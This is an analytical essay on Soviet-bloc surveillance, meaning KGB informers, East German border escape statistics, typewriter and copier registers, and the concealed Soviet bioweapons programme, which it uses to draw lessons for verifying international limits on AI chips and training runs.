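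In 1975 Yuri Andropov, the chairman of the KGB, told the party leadership how well its warnings worked. The KGB had given them to about 121,000 people across the Soviet Union between 1967 and 1974, and courts had later tried only 150 of those people. Harrison points out that even if the true number of repeat offenders were 50 times higher, the rate would be about 6%, which is low by the standards of Western prisons. Lithuania's rate of warnings was twice the Soviet average.

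The arithmetic is sound, but the figure is weak evidence of how many crimes the warnings prevented. Most people who told a joke about the party would never have gone on to commit treason, even without a warning. The KGB also had a large say in who went to court, and it could warn someone a second time instead. Prosecutions for state crimes fell by more than half between 1959–62 and 1971–74, but part of that fall must have come from the KGB warning people whom it would earlier have charged.

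### Kaunas, 1972

In March 1972 a petition for religious freedom with 17,000 Lithuanian signatures reached the West, even though about one priest in nine was by then an informer. In May a student, Romas Kalanta, burned himself to death outside a theatre in Kaunas, Lithuania's second city. The KGB's attempt to prevent demonstrations at his funeral made people angrier, and two days of disorder followed.

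The informers and warnings were supposed to prevent this. In 1969 the KGB was still complaining that it had too few informers in higher education to deal with problems in time. More informers might not have stopped Kalanta, since one man can plan his own death without telling anyone, though he was rumoured to belong to a group that drew lots. The petition is the clearer failure, because thousands of people had to know about it. It is uncertain whether the KGB missed it or knew and could not stop it.

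The authorities quickly regained control. They identified several hundred participants, mostly under 25 and many of them members of the communist youth league. They jailed a few, demoted others or sent them into the army, and gave most a warning. Lithuania then stayed quiet until 1988, when a mass independence movement appeared almost at once. In a 2013 talk summarised by the Hoover Institution, Harrison said such movements surprise the police because people hide their disloyalty more carefully the more powerful a dictator is, so a small incident can reveal far more of it than anyone expected.

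The KGB could recover in 1972 because officers could identify the protesters in the street and a warning could still change what they did next. A verifier who learned of a forbidden AI training run only after it finished would be in a worse position, since somebody might already have copied the model.

### Informers and whistleblowers

A whistleblower programme for an AI agreement would get its information from insiders, as the KGB's informer network did, but the two differ in most other ways.

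| | Informer | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The police pick someone with access, then persuade or pressure them | An employee decides alone, usually after seeing something wrong |
| What they report | Whatever the police ask about, including opinions and friendships, with no end date | A particular breach of a known rule |
| What protects them | Secrecy and the handler's goodwill | The law, and an outside body willing to enforce it |
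| What it depends on | The misplaced trust of the people around them | Staff who know the rule, think it matters and trust whoever receives the report |

The closest Soviet equivalent to whistleblowing was the unprompted letter, which the KGB did not rate highly, partly because the offences reported were hard to verify. If a man accused his neighbour of mocking the party, officers had one person's word against another's and had to send in an informer to settle it. By contrast, an inspector can check an engineer's report of a hall of 5,000 undeclared chips by visiting it. Reports about what declared chips are computing would be harder to check, and so more open to mistakes and grudges.

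A narrow rule should also do less damage to trust. Soviet citizens didn't know which remark might count against them, so they were careful about everything they said. AI companies could tell their staff exactly what to report to a verifier, and ordinary conversation would be exempt. Managers who meant to cheat would presumably tell fewer people, which would slow the work but also leave fewer possible whistleblowers.

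Legal protection for employees who report violations disappears when the violator is a government, because reporting a secret state project to foreign inspectors would probably be espionage under that state's law. Other governments would then have to recruit informers inside the project, and the KGB's experience suggests that this is slow. In August 1956 it planned to place informers among Lithuanians training as priests in Rome. Two were ready to go by October 1959, but they had to overcome the suspicions of teachers and classmates, and it took about three more years for the results to begin to look impressive. A large training run takes months, so an intelligence agency would need its source in place long before it had any reason to suspect a violation.

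## How many people got past the East German border?

Historians can estimate what share of the people who tried to cross East Germany's border got past it, because East and West both kept count. They can't say what share of forbidden plans the KGB's informers missed.

More than 3.4 million people left East Germany between 1945 and August 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. Most walked across the border or went through West Berlin. From then until the end of 1988, about 40,100 escaped through the border fortifications, according to the yearly figures in German History in Documents and Images' *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees (1961–1990)*.

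### What an escaper had to cross

The border with West Germany was 1,381 kilometres long. Around 1980, someone walking west first reached a restricted zone about five kilometres deep. Only people with permits could enter it, and police manned checkpoints on the roads. The state had expelled residents it considered unreliable and expected the rest to report strangers.

The signal fence stood at the far side of the zone, 500 to 1,000 metres short of the border. It was only two metres high, but its wires set off an alarm when anyone pulled or cut them. Guards found that it often malfunctioned. The strip beyond it had watchtowers, floodlights, dogs and a patrol road. The outer fence, which came next, was a steel mesh more than three metres high with holes too small for fingers. Mines covered some sectors. From 1970 the army also fitted parts of this fence with the SM-70, a device that fired steel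 fragments when someone disturbed its tripwire.

Soldiers also kept a six-metre strip of earth along the outer fence bare and smooth. Footprints in it showed guards that they had missed someone, and where and at what time of day that person had crossed, though the strip itself stopped nobody. The KGB's informer network had no comparable way to detect the people it missed. *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* (Hertle and Sälter, 2006) describes how the leadership used such knowledge to keep rebuilding the barriers, especially after successful escapes.

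### The army's count

At the end of the 1970s, the East German army reviewed every attempt it knew of to cross this border between 1 January 1974 and 30 November 1979. Jürgen Ritter and Peter Joachim Lapp give the results in *Die Grenze* (2007), a history of the border. Of the 4,956 people the army counted, police arrested 3,984 in the restricted zone, border guards stopped 743 further in, and 229 (4.6%) got across.

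Those three figures add up to exactly 4,956. The army also listed 205 people caught at the signal fence, 48 stopped by landmines, 43 stopped by SM-70s and 67 caught or shot at the outer fence. These 363 people must already be included in the 743, because adding them separately would make the total too high.

The figures allow a simple calculation of how the layers worked together. The restricted zone missed 972 of 4,956 people, or 19.6%. The inner strip then missed 229 of those 972, or 23.6%. Multiplying the two gives the overall miss rate:

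0.196 × 0.236 ≈ 0.046

Two barriers each let through about a fifth of the people who reached them, so together they let through fewer than one in twenty. Another layer that caught three-quarters of those who got past both would have cut the figure to about 1%.

Multiplying the two miss rates works here because the army measured the inner strip's rate on people who had already evaded the police. Multiplying separately measured rates is riskier, because the same advantage may get someone past both layers. The border guards who fled, for example, already had permission to be in the zone and knew where the patrols went. The plan to verify AI agreements with six layers of checks has the same problem, because an insider who can falsify a chip's records may also know which staff the inspectors will interview.

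The police caught four-fifths of the people in the study before they reached a fence. The permit rule explains much of this, because being in the border zone without a permit was already an offence and officers didn't have to prove what a stranger was planning. A ban on unregistered clusters of AI chips would give inspectors a similar advantage, because they would only have to find the chips, not work out what the chips were computing.

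But the permit rule also makes the army's total less reliable. Some of the people the police arrested may have been lost, drunk or visiting relatives, and officers had an incentive to record them as would-be escapers. Even if half of the 3,984 had no plan to cross, this error alone would only raise the success rate from 4.6% to 7.7%.

The army also recorded that 129 of the successful escapers had crossed in sectors without mines, 89 in minefields and 12 in sectors with SM-70s, which adds up to one more than its total for all successful escapers. Officers took these figures as proof that the SM-70 worked. It probably did, since the devices stopped 43 people and 12 got past them. But the number who got past also depends on how many people chose those sectors, and anyone who knew where the SM-70s were would have gone elsewhere.

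### Why other counts are so much higher

Western arrival figures show 3,897 people escaping through the fortifications in 1974–79, 17 times the army's 229. The two sides must have been counting different things. The Western figure presumably includes people who crossed in Berlin or by sea, or who hid in cars at official crossings, whereas the army was reporting on the fortified land border.

The Stasi kept broader totals, which Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) reproduces in simplified form for schools. For 1976 the Stasi recorded 951 successful escapes and 3,620 prevented ones, a success rate of 21%. For 1985, when fewer people tried, it recorded 627 and 1,509, or 29%.

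The counts differed most at the end. In figures from about 1988, the defence minister, Heinz Keßler, reported that the authorities had foiled 93% of 2,337 escape plans and that 173 people had crossed East Germany's borders. Stasi statisticians, who included other routes, counted 3,966 prevented escapes and 6,061 successful ones between January and November 1988. Of the people who succeeded, 5,454 had not returned from approved trips. Another 303 had crossed the borders of other socialist states, which leaves 304 for all other routes, including the fortified border.

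| Who counted | Period | What the count covers | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East German army | 1974 to November 1979 | Land border with West Germany | 4,956 | 229 | 4.6% |
| University of Greifswald | Up to 1989 | Baltic coast | about 5,600 | 913 | 16% |
| Stasi | 1976–79 | Several routes, not fully specified | 16,451 | 3,488 | 21% |
| Stasi | January to November 1988 | All routes, including trips abroad | 10,027 | 6,061 | 60% |

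Keßler's 93% may well have been accurate for the border defences, but it was a badly misleading guide to how well East Germany kept its people in. A body verifying AI agreements could make the same mistake if it published the share of cheats caught at declared data centres and left out chips that a developer had rented abroad.

### The Baltic coast

The coast was harder to fence, but patrols and controls made it what the University of Greifswald calls an "invisible wall". The university estimates that about 5,600 people tried to escape by sea. The authorities arrested roughly 80% of them, 913 (about 16%) succeeded, and at least 174 died.

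Escapers were about three and a half times as likely to succeed by sea as in the army's study of the land border. The comparison is rough, because the Baltic figures cover a much longer period and may omit people who drowned unnoticed. *Todesfälle bei Fluchtversuchen über die Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten* (2024), a summary of later research, lists 135 confirmed and 105 suspected deaths in the Baltic.

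Most escapers still avoided the sea. Only 12 of the 717 people whom the Stasi investigated in 1976 had planned to go that way. Attempts by sea rose sharply in 1977, but Stasi investigators saw no further rise in 1978. Escapers had better odds of arriving by sea, but they faced a real danger of drowning, and few people had a boat or could swim that far.

### Going around the fence

As the fortifications improved, a growing share of escapers went around them. The table gives totals of the yearly figures in German History in Documents and Images.

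| Period | Escaped through the fortifications | Escaped through other countries or by similar routes | Fortifications' share of escapes | Left with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962–70 | 21,105 | 62,416 | 25% | 146,129 |
| 1971–79 | 7,816 | 36,645 | 18% | 85,434 |
| 1980–88 | 2,673 | 36,004 | 7% | 150,918 |

Other published totals for escapes through other countries are up to a quarter lower for the earlier periods, but almost the same for 1980–88 (36,152). With either set of totals, about 13 people escaped by other routes in the 1980s for each one who got through the fortifications.

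Criminologists call such a shift displacement, and here it was only partial. As the border got harder to cross, escapes through other countries fell by about 40% between the 1960s and the 1970s and then stayed level, so the total number of illegal departures more than halved. Escapes through other countries rose only at the end of the 1980s, from 2,259 in 1983 to 9,115 in 1988, when East Germany was letting more people travel.

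The Stasi's own cases are better evidence that people were choosing routes. In *Staatsfeindlicher Menschenhandel und andere Angriffe gegen die Staatsgrenze*, a statistical appendix for 1978, Stasi investigators counted 781 East Germans who had tried or planned to leave illegally. Of these, 511 (65%) had meant to go through another socialist country. Investigators had put the share at 54% for 1975 and 56% for 1976, though they may not have counted in quite the same way each year.

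Hungary accounted for much of the change. Leaving aside people who used organised smugglers, the number of suspects heading for its border rose from 138 in 1977 to 186 in 1978. MfS analysts wrote that many of the suspects had expected Hungary's border with Austria and Yugoslavia to be lightly guarded and reachable without passing through a restricted zone. The analysts blamed Western media for spreading this idea, but agreed that there was no restricted zone.

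These counts include only people who were caught, so better police work in Hungary could also have raised them. But Stasi officers had questioned the suspects about their reasons, so the Stasi's explanation makes a real change of route more likely.

Money and contacts mattered too. MfS investigators recorded that 157 of the 781 suspects had hidden in vehicles or planned to, 117 of them with smuggling groups. Another 79 had used tools or equipment to get over barriers, and only 15 had tried or planned to swim or dive. Doctors, who were in demand in the West, seldom tried to cross the border alone. According to Stasi findings for 1978, charted by bpb, smugglers brought out 71% of the doctors who escaped, 17% used trips to the West, and 7% crossed the border by themselves. So the 4.6% in the army's study mostly measures people who had no better option. A company or government that wanted to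 hide a large AI training run would have far more money to find one.

A few people flew over the border. In September 1979 two families, eight people in all, crossed in a home-made hot-air balloon. The Stasi later reported stopping 72 plans to leave by balloon or other aircraft and arresting 151 people, according to a document in Stasi-Mediathek. Stasi-Mediathek explains that barriers on the ground were useless against aircraft, so officers had to discover the building work or the launch preparations. They again needed tips and informers to do this.

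### Arrests by other countries' police

East Germany depended on the Czechoslovak and Hungarian police to stop people leaving through those countries. The Stasi's table for 1978 shows where the 511 people who had planned to leave that way were arrested, with the 1977 figures for comparison.

| Place of arrest | 1977 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | 80 | 61 |
| Czechoslovakia | 283 | 250 |
| Hungary | 126 | 151 |
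| Bulgaria | 60 | 30 |
| Poland | 33 | 11 |
| Romania | 11 | 8 |
| Soviet Union | 3 | 0 |
| Yugoslavia | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 597 | 511 |

Of the people stopped in 1978, East Germany arrested only 12% on its own territory. The other 88% had already left the country.

Yugoslavia, which was communist but outside the Soviet bloc, was a gap in this system. By MfS figures, 70 of the people caught in 1978 had planned to cross into it, mostly from Hungary. The number rose to 93 in 1979 and 150 in 1980. Police elsewhere arrested nearly all of these suspects before they got there. MfS investigators noted that West German embassies had given two East Germans West German passports in 1980. People who reached Yugoslavia and travelled on to the West don't appear in the table, so the near absence of arrests there doesn't show how many got through.

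The arrangement failed in September 1989, when Hungary, an ally, let East Germans cross freely into Austria. Tens of thousands did so within weeks, while the fortifications on East Germany's border with West Germany were still standing. Over the whole year, 343,854 people left East Germany, up from 39,832 in 1988, although the 1989 total includes those who left after the Berlin Wall opened in November.

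A limit on AI chips would have the same weakness if developers could ship chips to a country outside the agreement, or rent them there. The limit would then depend on that country's willingness to help, however well the signatories watched their own data centres.

### Those who never tried

The success rates above leave out people who never tried to cross. The army's study gives an average of about 840 attempts a year, in a country of more than 16 million. Before the Wall, more than 200,000 people had left each year on average. If that many had kept trying and 4.6% had succeeded, more than 9,000 a year would have crossed the land border, compared with the roughly 40 who did.

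Most of that difference comes from people who didn't attempt the crossing, and counts of attempts don't show why they didn't. Fear kept many at home. Others had already left, chose a different route or waited for an exit permit, which many more people could realistically hope to get in the 1980s. In 1984 alone the government let nearly 35,000 people leave. Historians can't tell how many attempts each of these causes prevented.

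Deterrence also changes who tries to cross. If cautious people don't try, those who do may be unusually reckless or unusually well prepared. Their success rate is then a poor guide to an ordinary person's odds, or to what would happen under a weaker threat.

People who tried to cross this border risked death or prison. Hertle and Sälter cite the military principle that barriers are fully effective only when guards cover them with gunfire, and add that East Germany's leaders believed only a threat to kill would stop people leaving in large numbers. Prosecutors later proved 270 killings between 1949 and 1989. Courts also sent more than 75,000 people to prison for trying to escape, typically for one to two years. In May 1974, in the first months covered by the army's study, the party leader Erich Honecker told the National Defence Council to aim for no breaches of the border. The Konrad Adenauer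 Foundation published the minutes as *Einwandfreies Schussfeld gewährleisten*, a title taken from the demand for a clear field of fire.

The army had cleared the mines from the border by 1985, and escapes through the fortifications rose from 160 that year to 210 in 1986, 288 in 1987 and 590 in 1988. The increase hints that the mines had deterred some people, but their removal may explain only part of it. The guards still had their rifles, and political change in Moscow and easier travel were raising hopes at the same time.

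An inspectorate for AI chips could copy the permits and the overlapping checks, but it would have to deter people with fines, prosecutions or the loss of chip supplies. Those penalties could strongly deter a company with customers and shareholders, but they would probably have less effect on a government that believed a secret AI project was vital to its survival. Inspectors would need a high chance of catching such a government because they could not rely on fear of punishment.

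## Did registering typewriters and copying machines stop underground printing?

Anyone with a typewriter could produce a banned text at home, so censors, unlike East Germany's border guards, had no strip of land to watch. Several communist governments therefore tried to keep track of the machines. Their registers are the closest historical match to a register of AI chips, which most compute limits would need.

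A typist could make several copies at once by putting carbon paper between the sheets. If a text began as five copies and each reader typed five more, there would be 155 copies after three rounds (5 + 25 + 125), and nobody would have needed more than one typewriter. Duplicators, which print from a prepared master sheet, were much faster. The authorities worried about what the copies contained. The Bukovsky Archive's *Changes in samizdat* (2016), a translated KGB report from January 1971, describes texts that proposed limiting the Communist Party's monopoly on power and allowing a legal opposition.

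### Romania's two registers

A Romanian decree of 9 July 1950 ordered owners of typewriters and duplicators to register them with the militia, the ordinary police. According to the CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950), a report the agency labelled unevaluated, the government meant to confiscate machines from people it distrusted, hoping to stop clandestine leaflets, calls for sabotage and insulting letters to party officials.

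In 1983 the government tried again with new restrictions on both typewriters and copying machines, which Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's *Situation Report* (1983) listed on 18 April. The decree took effect ten days later. Its stated purpose, according to Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter*, was to stop troublemakers from typing anti-communist leaflets.

In Romania, owners had to take their typewriters to a police station, where officers recorded each machine and "fingerprinted" it, presumably by taking a sample of its type. The police gave permits to loyal citizens but refused them to people they considered enemies of the regime, and confiscated those people's typewriters without compensation. This account comes from *Typewriters Declared “Deadly Weapons”* (1983), an article in *The Eighth Hungarian Tribe*, an émigré magazine that was fiercely hostile to Ceaușescu.

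The magazine also describes an 84-year-old widow in Cluj who reported her late husband's typewriter, which was in the attic and too heavy for her to carry. She offered to give it to the police. A week later they collected it and arrested her for owning an unregistered machine, and a court sentenced her to three months in jail. The story may be exaggerated, but if people in Cluj believed it, it gave them a good reason to keep quiet about old typewriters.

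Typewriter owners in Romania had to register their machines repeatedly. Far Outliers' *Romania’s Anti-Hoarding Laws, 1985* (2022) reproduces part of an anonymous article from the *New York Review of Books* of October 1986, which says that owners had to present their typewriters every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. The writer was probably the sociologist Pavel Câmpeanu, a former cellmate of Ceaușescu. RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, says he smuggled an article out to the magazine, whose editors hid his name and presented him as a visitor. The Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) also describes yearly registration, and adds that owners had to explain why they needed a typewriter and that shops did not sell them.

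Romania set up a second register in 1983 with much the same aim as the first in 1950, so the first had evidently not solved the problem. A list of owners goes out of date as people sell their machines, move house or die. The CIA's account of the 1950 decree also doesn't mention type samples, and without them a list of owners is little help in tracing a page. The yearly inspections probably dealt with both problems, since officers could update the list and notice altered keys.

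### What other states controlled

Other governments in the Soviet bloc chose different things to control.

| State | Year of rule | What it covered | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania | 1950 | Typewriters and duplicators | Register with the police |
| East Germany | 1965 | Every printed or duplicated item | Get a permit for each item |
| Czechoslovakia (Slovak part) | 1970 | Presses, duplicators and photocopiers | Get a ministry's consent to buy, hold or use a machine |
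| Romania | 1983 | Typewriters and copying machines | Get a police permit and return for inspection |
| Poland | 1984 | Presses, duplicators, photocopiers and screen-printing equipment | Get a licence or register the machine, and log each job |

The Slovak Ministry of Industry's *Vyhláška o zriaďovaní a pôsobnosti tlačiarní a rozmnožovní* (1970), a decree on printing works and copy shops, aimed to stop machines, skilled staff and materials from being scattered. By the end of 1971 organisations had to list every machine's type, serial number, maker, year, location and capacity. They also had to log each job and its number of copies, and print their abbreviation and the job number on the product. Anyone who scrapped a press had 30 days to report it, with a certificate from the state scrap company.

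Poland's rules of August 1984, published in the official gazette, Dziennik Ustaw (1984), look even more like a chip register. An institution that used a duplicator or photocopier only for its own needs did not need a licence, but it had to register a new machine within 14 days. It gave the serial number, the maker, the source, the reason for needing the machine and the name of a responsible person. The registration document also authorised the holder to buy printing supplies, so it would have been harder to get supplies for an unregistered machine. Printers had to keep their order books for ten years.

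The Polish list included hand-operated screen-printing equipment but not typewriters. Anyone can build the simplest kind of screen-printing equipment, a frame with cloth stretched over it, and a homemade frame has no serial number. Churches could use duplicators for their own purposes if they registered them.

East Germany relied more on controlling what people produced. Lubas, Eschberger and Ludwig (1983), in a dissertation for the Stasi, pointed out that the 1965 order applied regardless of the number of copies or the equipment used. An officer could therefore establish an offence from an unapproved leaflet alone, without finding the machine. The wording was broad enough to cover a page printed from a home computer, although home computers did not exist when officials wrote it.

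### Matching a page to a machine

On an ordinary typewriter, each letter sits on its own piece of metal. Letters chip, tilt and wear with use, so two machines of the same model come to print differently. An examiner can identify the make from the shape and spacing of the letters, then compare the small defects with those on sample sheets. This works only if the police hold a sample from the right machine and nobody has changed the type since the sample was taken. A match identifies only the typewriter, and an office typewriter might have a dozen users.

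A Soviet investigation in 1969–70 shows how much investigators could learn from typeface evidence. Mitrokhin (2007) summarises it in *Tracking down writers of anonymous letters and leaflets, 1957-74*, from KGB files he had copied as the organisation's archivist. On 7 November 1969 someone distributed leaflets in Sverdlovsk, and the KGB collected 60 of them. Specialists established that the author had used a foreign portable typewriter and guessed from the content that he was 17 to 20 years old. In April 1970 more leaflets appeared, with a different text but produced on the same machine.

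The typewriter had linked the two batches but had not led the KGB to its owner. After identical leaflets turned up in the town of Serov on 1 May, officers narrowed their search to 176 students. People in the area told them that one of these students had belonged to a group that later called itself "Free Russia", and the KGB arrested its members. The two leaders were born in 1945 and 1946, making them older than the specialists had guessed. A register with type samples might have shortened the search if the portable had been on it.

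The Czech secret police had other techniques. The Czech Security Services Archive's *How to Identify an Anonymous Writer* presents several cases, and none of them turned on a typewriter:

- When someone sent mocking verses to staff at a research institute, officers sealed the letter in a waterproof wrapper and tested it for fingerprints, biological traces and handwriting.
- They ran similar tests on a message that its sender had made from letters cut out of a magazine.
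- They suspected a former officer of writing an anonymous letter to his old colleagues, so they compared it with his handwriting in an informer file he had once kept.
- After someone wrote an insult on a wall in Prague's municipal court, officers searched the site and questioned witnesses, who had seen nothing. They seem to have left it there.

### How many authors did the police find?

The KGB's report for 1967 recorded 11,856 anonymous leaflets and other documents and 1,198 identified authors (KGB 1968). The report does not give separate results for typewriters. We also can't calculate a success rate from these figures, because the report does not estimate how many authors there were in total.

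The KGB's *On the Results of Search for Authors of Anti-Soviet Anonymous Documents* (1976) attributes the documents of 1975 to 1,629 authors, of whom officers identified 1,277, or 78%. They could trace a smaller share of the documents, and that share varied a great deal by type.

| Type of document | Counted in 1975 | Traced to an identified author | Share traced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pamphlets | 6,476 | 3,210 | 50% |
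| Letters | 3,255 | 3,045 | 94% |
| Petitions | 475 | 347 | 73% |
| All | 10,206 | 6,602 | 65% |

Letters were probably easier to trace than pamphlets because they often contained a personal grievance that could help identify the author. By subtraction, the 352 authors whom the KGB did not find had distributed about ten documents each, twice as many as the authors it found, so the most productive authors were apparently also the best at hiding.

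These are shares of the cases the KGB knew about, so they aren't detection rates. A party official who received an abusive letter would normally hand it in, but someone who found a pamphlet might keep or burn it. The KGB also had to guess how many people were behind the documents it couldn't trace. The same report mentions warrants for 964 people who had distributed more than 14,000 documents in 1975, which is more documents than its stated total for the year. If all 964 were additional authors, the KGB had identified only 57%.

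In 1987 the result was almost the same. The KGB (1988) counted 1,663 people involved in anonymous materials and had identified 1,312 authors, or 79%. These totals don't show that better machines were making authors harder to trace.

Even so, the report for 1975 says that the volume of anonymous material made with printing type, photocopiers and templates was still growing in Moscow, Leningrad, Riga, Sverdlovsk and other big cities. Few Soviet citizens could have owned a photocopier, so the photocopied material must have come mostly from machines at work. An office could keep track of its copier without knowing what employees copied on it after hours.

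Most of the people the KGB caught were not running an underground press. It classified only 59 of the 1,277 authors as acting from hostile convictions. The report's example of an identified author is a naval captain and senior instructor at a military academy who had sent the party leadership an anonymous letter full of insults and threats. The KGB's results are therefore much better evidence about lone letter-writers than about organised publishers.

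### Why Romania had less samizdat than Poland or Lithuania

The best-known organised publication in Soviet Lithuania was the *Chronicle of the Catholic Church in Lithuania*, which recorded the persecution of Catholics. Priests and nuns published 81 issues between March 1972 and March 1989, about one every eleven weeks. They used typewriters and home-made copying machines, and at first made only 100 to 300 copies of each issue. Between 1973 and 1983 the KGB arrested 17 people connected with it, including the editor, Sigitas Tamkevičius, but another editor took over and the *Chronicle* continued.

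Underground publishers in Poland issued hundreds of periodicals in the 1980s, many of them connected with Solidarity, the trade union that the government banned in 1982. Poland had required printing firms to hold licences since 1949, and the underground press was already large when the government introduced a new register in 1984.

Romania had a much smaller underground press. Radio Romania International's *The Underground Press in Communist Romania* (2016) attributes this to the harshness of Ceaușescu's political police, the Securitate, and presents typewriter registration as one of its methods. Ernő Borbély, a philosophy teacher interviewed for the piece, founded an underground group for Romania's Hungarian minority. He kept its core to three people because he assumed the Securitate was listening everywhere. The group got many of its texts from Hungary, Austria and France, and hoped to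 send its own to Western radio stations for broadcast back into Romania.

Borbély's account fits the idea that fear mattered more than a shortage of machines. He was limiting the number of people who could betray him, and three people need only one typewriter. But a group that expects to be traced through its typewriter will type less, so the register may have been one of the things people feared. The scarcity of typewriters in Romanian shops would also have mattered, even if the police had never matched a page to a machine.

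The Catholic Church gave Lithuanian and Polish publishers a network of people who already trusted each other and met for legitimate reasons, which Romanian dissidents mostly lacked. Visitors carried photographic film of the *Chronicle* out of Lithuania in souvenirs, and Vatican Radio and other stations read it on air, so a few hundred typed copies could reach a much larger audience. Restricting duplicators did not prevent this. Registering domestic machines also could not stop texts from arriving in the post. In 1967 the KGB confiscated more than 114,000 letters and packets with banned printed matter from international mail.

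Comparing countries is a poor way to test whether registers worked, because a state may have registered duplicators in response to a large underground press. Registers would then appear alongside underground presses even if they reduced underground printing. Romania would provide a better test if someone counted the leaflets its police collected in the years just before and after 1983. On present evidence, registration probably made it riskier to type a leaflet in Romania, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient to suppress samizdat.

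### How AI chips differ from typewriters

A register of AI chips would have one large advantage over Romania's register of typewriters, because a powerful AI model needs a great many chips, while one unregistered typewriter was enough to produce a leaflet. A single Nvidia H100 at full speed would need about 32 years to reach even the low training limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A register could therefore miss some chips and still work, provided that nobody gathered enough of the missing ones or linked them over a network.

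| | Typewriter | AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | One | Thousands, to train a leading model within months |
| Price | Within reach of a household | About $30,000 for an H100-equivalent in 2025 |
| Size | Portable | Portable singly, but a large cluster fills a building |
| Power | None for a manual machine | About 1 kilowatt each |
| Source | Many makers, with old machines in private hands | Few makers, with most chips in data centres |
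| Mark on the product | Worn letters can identify the machine | No known equivalent in a finished model |

Power use can reveal a machine that nobody has registered. According to the KGB's report for 1967, its search squads found the addresses of 500 owners of unregistered radio transmitters. A transmitter gives off a signal whenever someone uses it, so the police could find it without a tip, whereas a typewriter gives off only some noise. Power use could similarly help inspectors find ten thousand AI chips, but it would be much less helpful for finding sixteen, so a threshold that low would make them depend much more on records, tips and searches.

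Registering chips early would also help. Romania tried to list machines that had been in circulation for decades, whereas chip makers could record each serial number at the factory. But millions of AI chips have already left the factory, and some have been smuggled. A government that wants their current owners to come forward should promise not to punish them for it, which the police in Cluj apparently did not do for the widow. It could also copy Poland, which tied supplies to registration, for instance by allowing repairs and software updates only for registered chips.

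AI chips are harder to trace than typewriters. A typed page carries evidence of the machine that made it, so the police could work backwards from a leaflet. An inspector who found an illegal AI model could not do the same, because the finished file does not identify the chips that trained it. The inspector would need logs from training, which a developer who broke the limits would have reason to falsify.

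A chip register also becomes less useful once training is over, because a finished model can spread as easily as a leaflet and needs far fewer chips to run. If a developer in a country without a register published one, a government with a perfect list of the chips in its own country would be in much the same position as Romania's police when banned texts arrived from France.

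## How did governments hide forbidden programmes from other governments?

Unlike a Romanian with an unregistered typewriter, a government that breaks a treaty controls the police and can use them to keep its own staff quiet. An agreement on AI compute would have to catch governments like this. The Soviet Union and Iraq were two examples, and enough of their papers and former staff have reached the outside world to show how each kept its secrets and how they came out. The Soviet bloc also spent four decades evading a Western embargo on computers.

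### The Soviet germ weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which states began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Britain's draft had also banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) dates the Soviet Union's decision to massively expand its biological weapons programme to the end of 1971, a few months before the signing. The Soviet Union was already breaking the convention when it came into force in March 1975.

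The Soviet biological weapons programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were kept ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. Many of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, an officially civilian organisation.

A University of Maryland (2013) presentation of the history that Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas describes two cover stories used at Biopreparat institutes. Each institute had an "open legend" that it did civilian research, which was true of about 15% of the work. Staff who needed to know more were told a "closed legend", that they were developing defences against germ attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people had that clearance.

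Many others must have guessed. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's research council, said that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for. But a scientist who guessed the purpose might still not have known that the work was illegal, and so might not have known there was a violation to report. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the convention had come into force but left out the articles containing the ban, and Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about it. The KGB had two departments in every institute, which controlled documents and communications. Scientists also had to attend briefings at which KGB officers told them the United States was running the same kind of programme (Zilinskas 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*).

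### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter in a vent at an anthrax plant. Spores drifted downwind and killed at least 68 people.

News of the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk took six months to reach the West. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) traces it to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt with links to Soviet émigrés, which printed a brief report in October 1979 and fuller ones early the next year. American analysts looked closely at satellite images and intercepted signals from spring 1979 only after these reports appeared. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defence minister.

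The Soviet government said the victims had eaten tainted meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in the area and vets had reported sick animals before doctors reported sick people. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to look at the evidence. He was not convinced that there had been a leak. An American professor who had lived in the city that spring told Meselson that he had noticed nothing unusual. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

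His doubts were reasonable at the time. The American government had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain" in South-East Asia. Investigators, including Meselson, found that charge unsubstantiated, which made the next accusation easier to dismiss.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, admitted the truth as Russia's president in 1992, 13 years after the leak. Meselson's team then went to the city, examined preserved tissue from the victims and showed that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Even then, Meselson estimated that at most a gram had leaked, an amount defensive research could explain, while American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds.

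### A defector, and what he changed

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention came into force. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Leitenberg and the surviving Soviet documents point to October.) Western governments had correctly believed that the Soviet Union was cheating, but Pasechnik's account showed that the programme was, according to the Federation of American Scientists, ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated.

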